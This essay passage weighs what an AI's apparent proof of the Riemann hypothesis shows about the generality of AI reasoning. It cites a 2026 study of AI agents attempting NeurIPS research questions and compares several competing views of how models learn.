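Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Understanding AI, by contrast, raises the possibility that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

There is a little direct evidence from AI research. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way. It is easy to test whether code runs, but a good paper also needs a convincing experiment and a sensible reading of the results,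 which are harder to test. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have judged the agents' work against their own approach to the question.

How far success in mathematics carries over to other fields may depend on when the model needs the checker. If it needs the checker only during training, the habits it learns there, such as trying another approach when one fails, might also help with a legal argument or a business plan. If it also needs the checker to discard thousands of failed attempts while solving a problem, it will be much less useful where nobody can say which attempts have failed. Developers could test this by giving a model open problems without access to a proof checker such as Lean, allowing it one final answer to each, and having mathematicians judge them.

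### How the four views explain the results

Leading experts did not expect to see the quasi-Riemann proof in their lifetimes. According to Mowshowitz, Tao said five weeks before the Riemann proof that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050 as a possible date. Someone who thinks that models reproduce familiar kinds of task can still call the quasi-Riemann proof familiar because it used known methods, but they would be using "familiar" broadly enough to include a result this unexpected.

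The results fit better with the view that varied training produces general procedures. According to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and a model that had learned only separate kinds of problem would have trouble combining so many of them. But the proofs are all in mathematics and closely related fields, so they don't show that the same procedures would work on a subject with less training data or no clear answers.

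The view that each ability needs its own training data would predict that gap. Mathematics has an enormous literature, and developers can score a model's attempts automatically. The view also explains why some agents can do the engineering for a research paper but cannot produce results its authors accept. However, it has to allow for much transfer within mathematics, because no training example contained these solutions. If "its own training data" can mean solved problems from all of number theory, a single ability is very broad.

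These solutions are consistent with Sutton's claim that imitation alone cannot make discoveries, because the systems that found them also test their proposals and keep the ones that work. Reinforcement learning on scored problems may also have improved the proposals, either by adding abilities or by bringing out ones the systems already had.

The Riemann proof could be strong evidence against Byrnes's expectation that models with fixed weights get stuck when a field needs concepts that nobody has invented. If Claude developed a new theory in text and then used it to prove the hypothesis, written notes can do more than he thinks. The proof would not count against his claim if it turns out to be a huge combination of existing methods. Mathematicians may need months or years to find out which it is.
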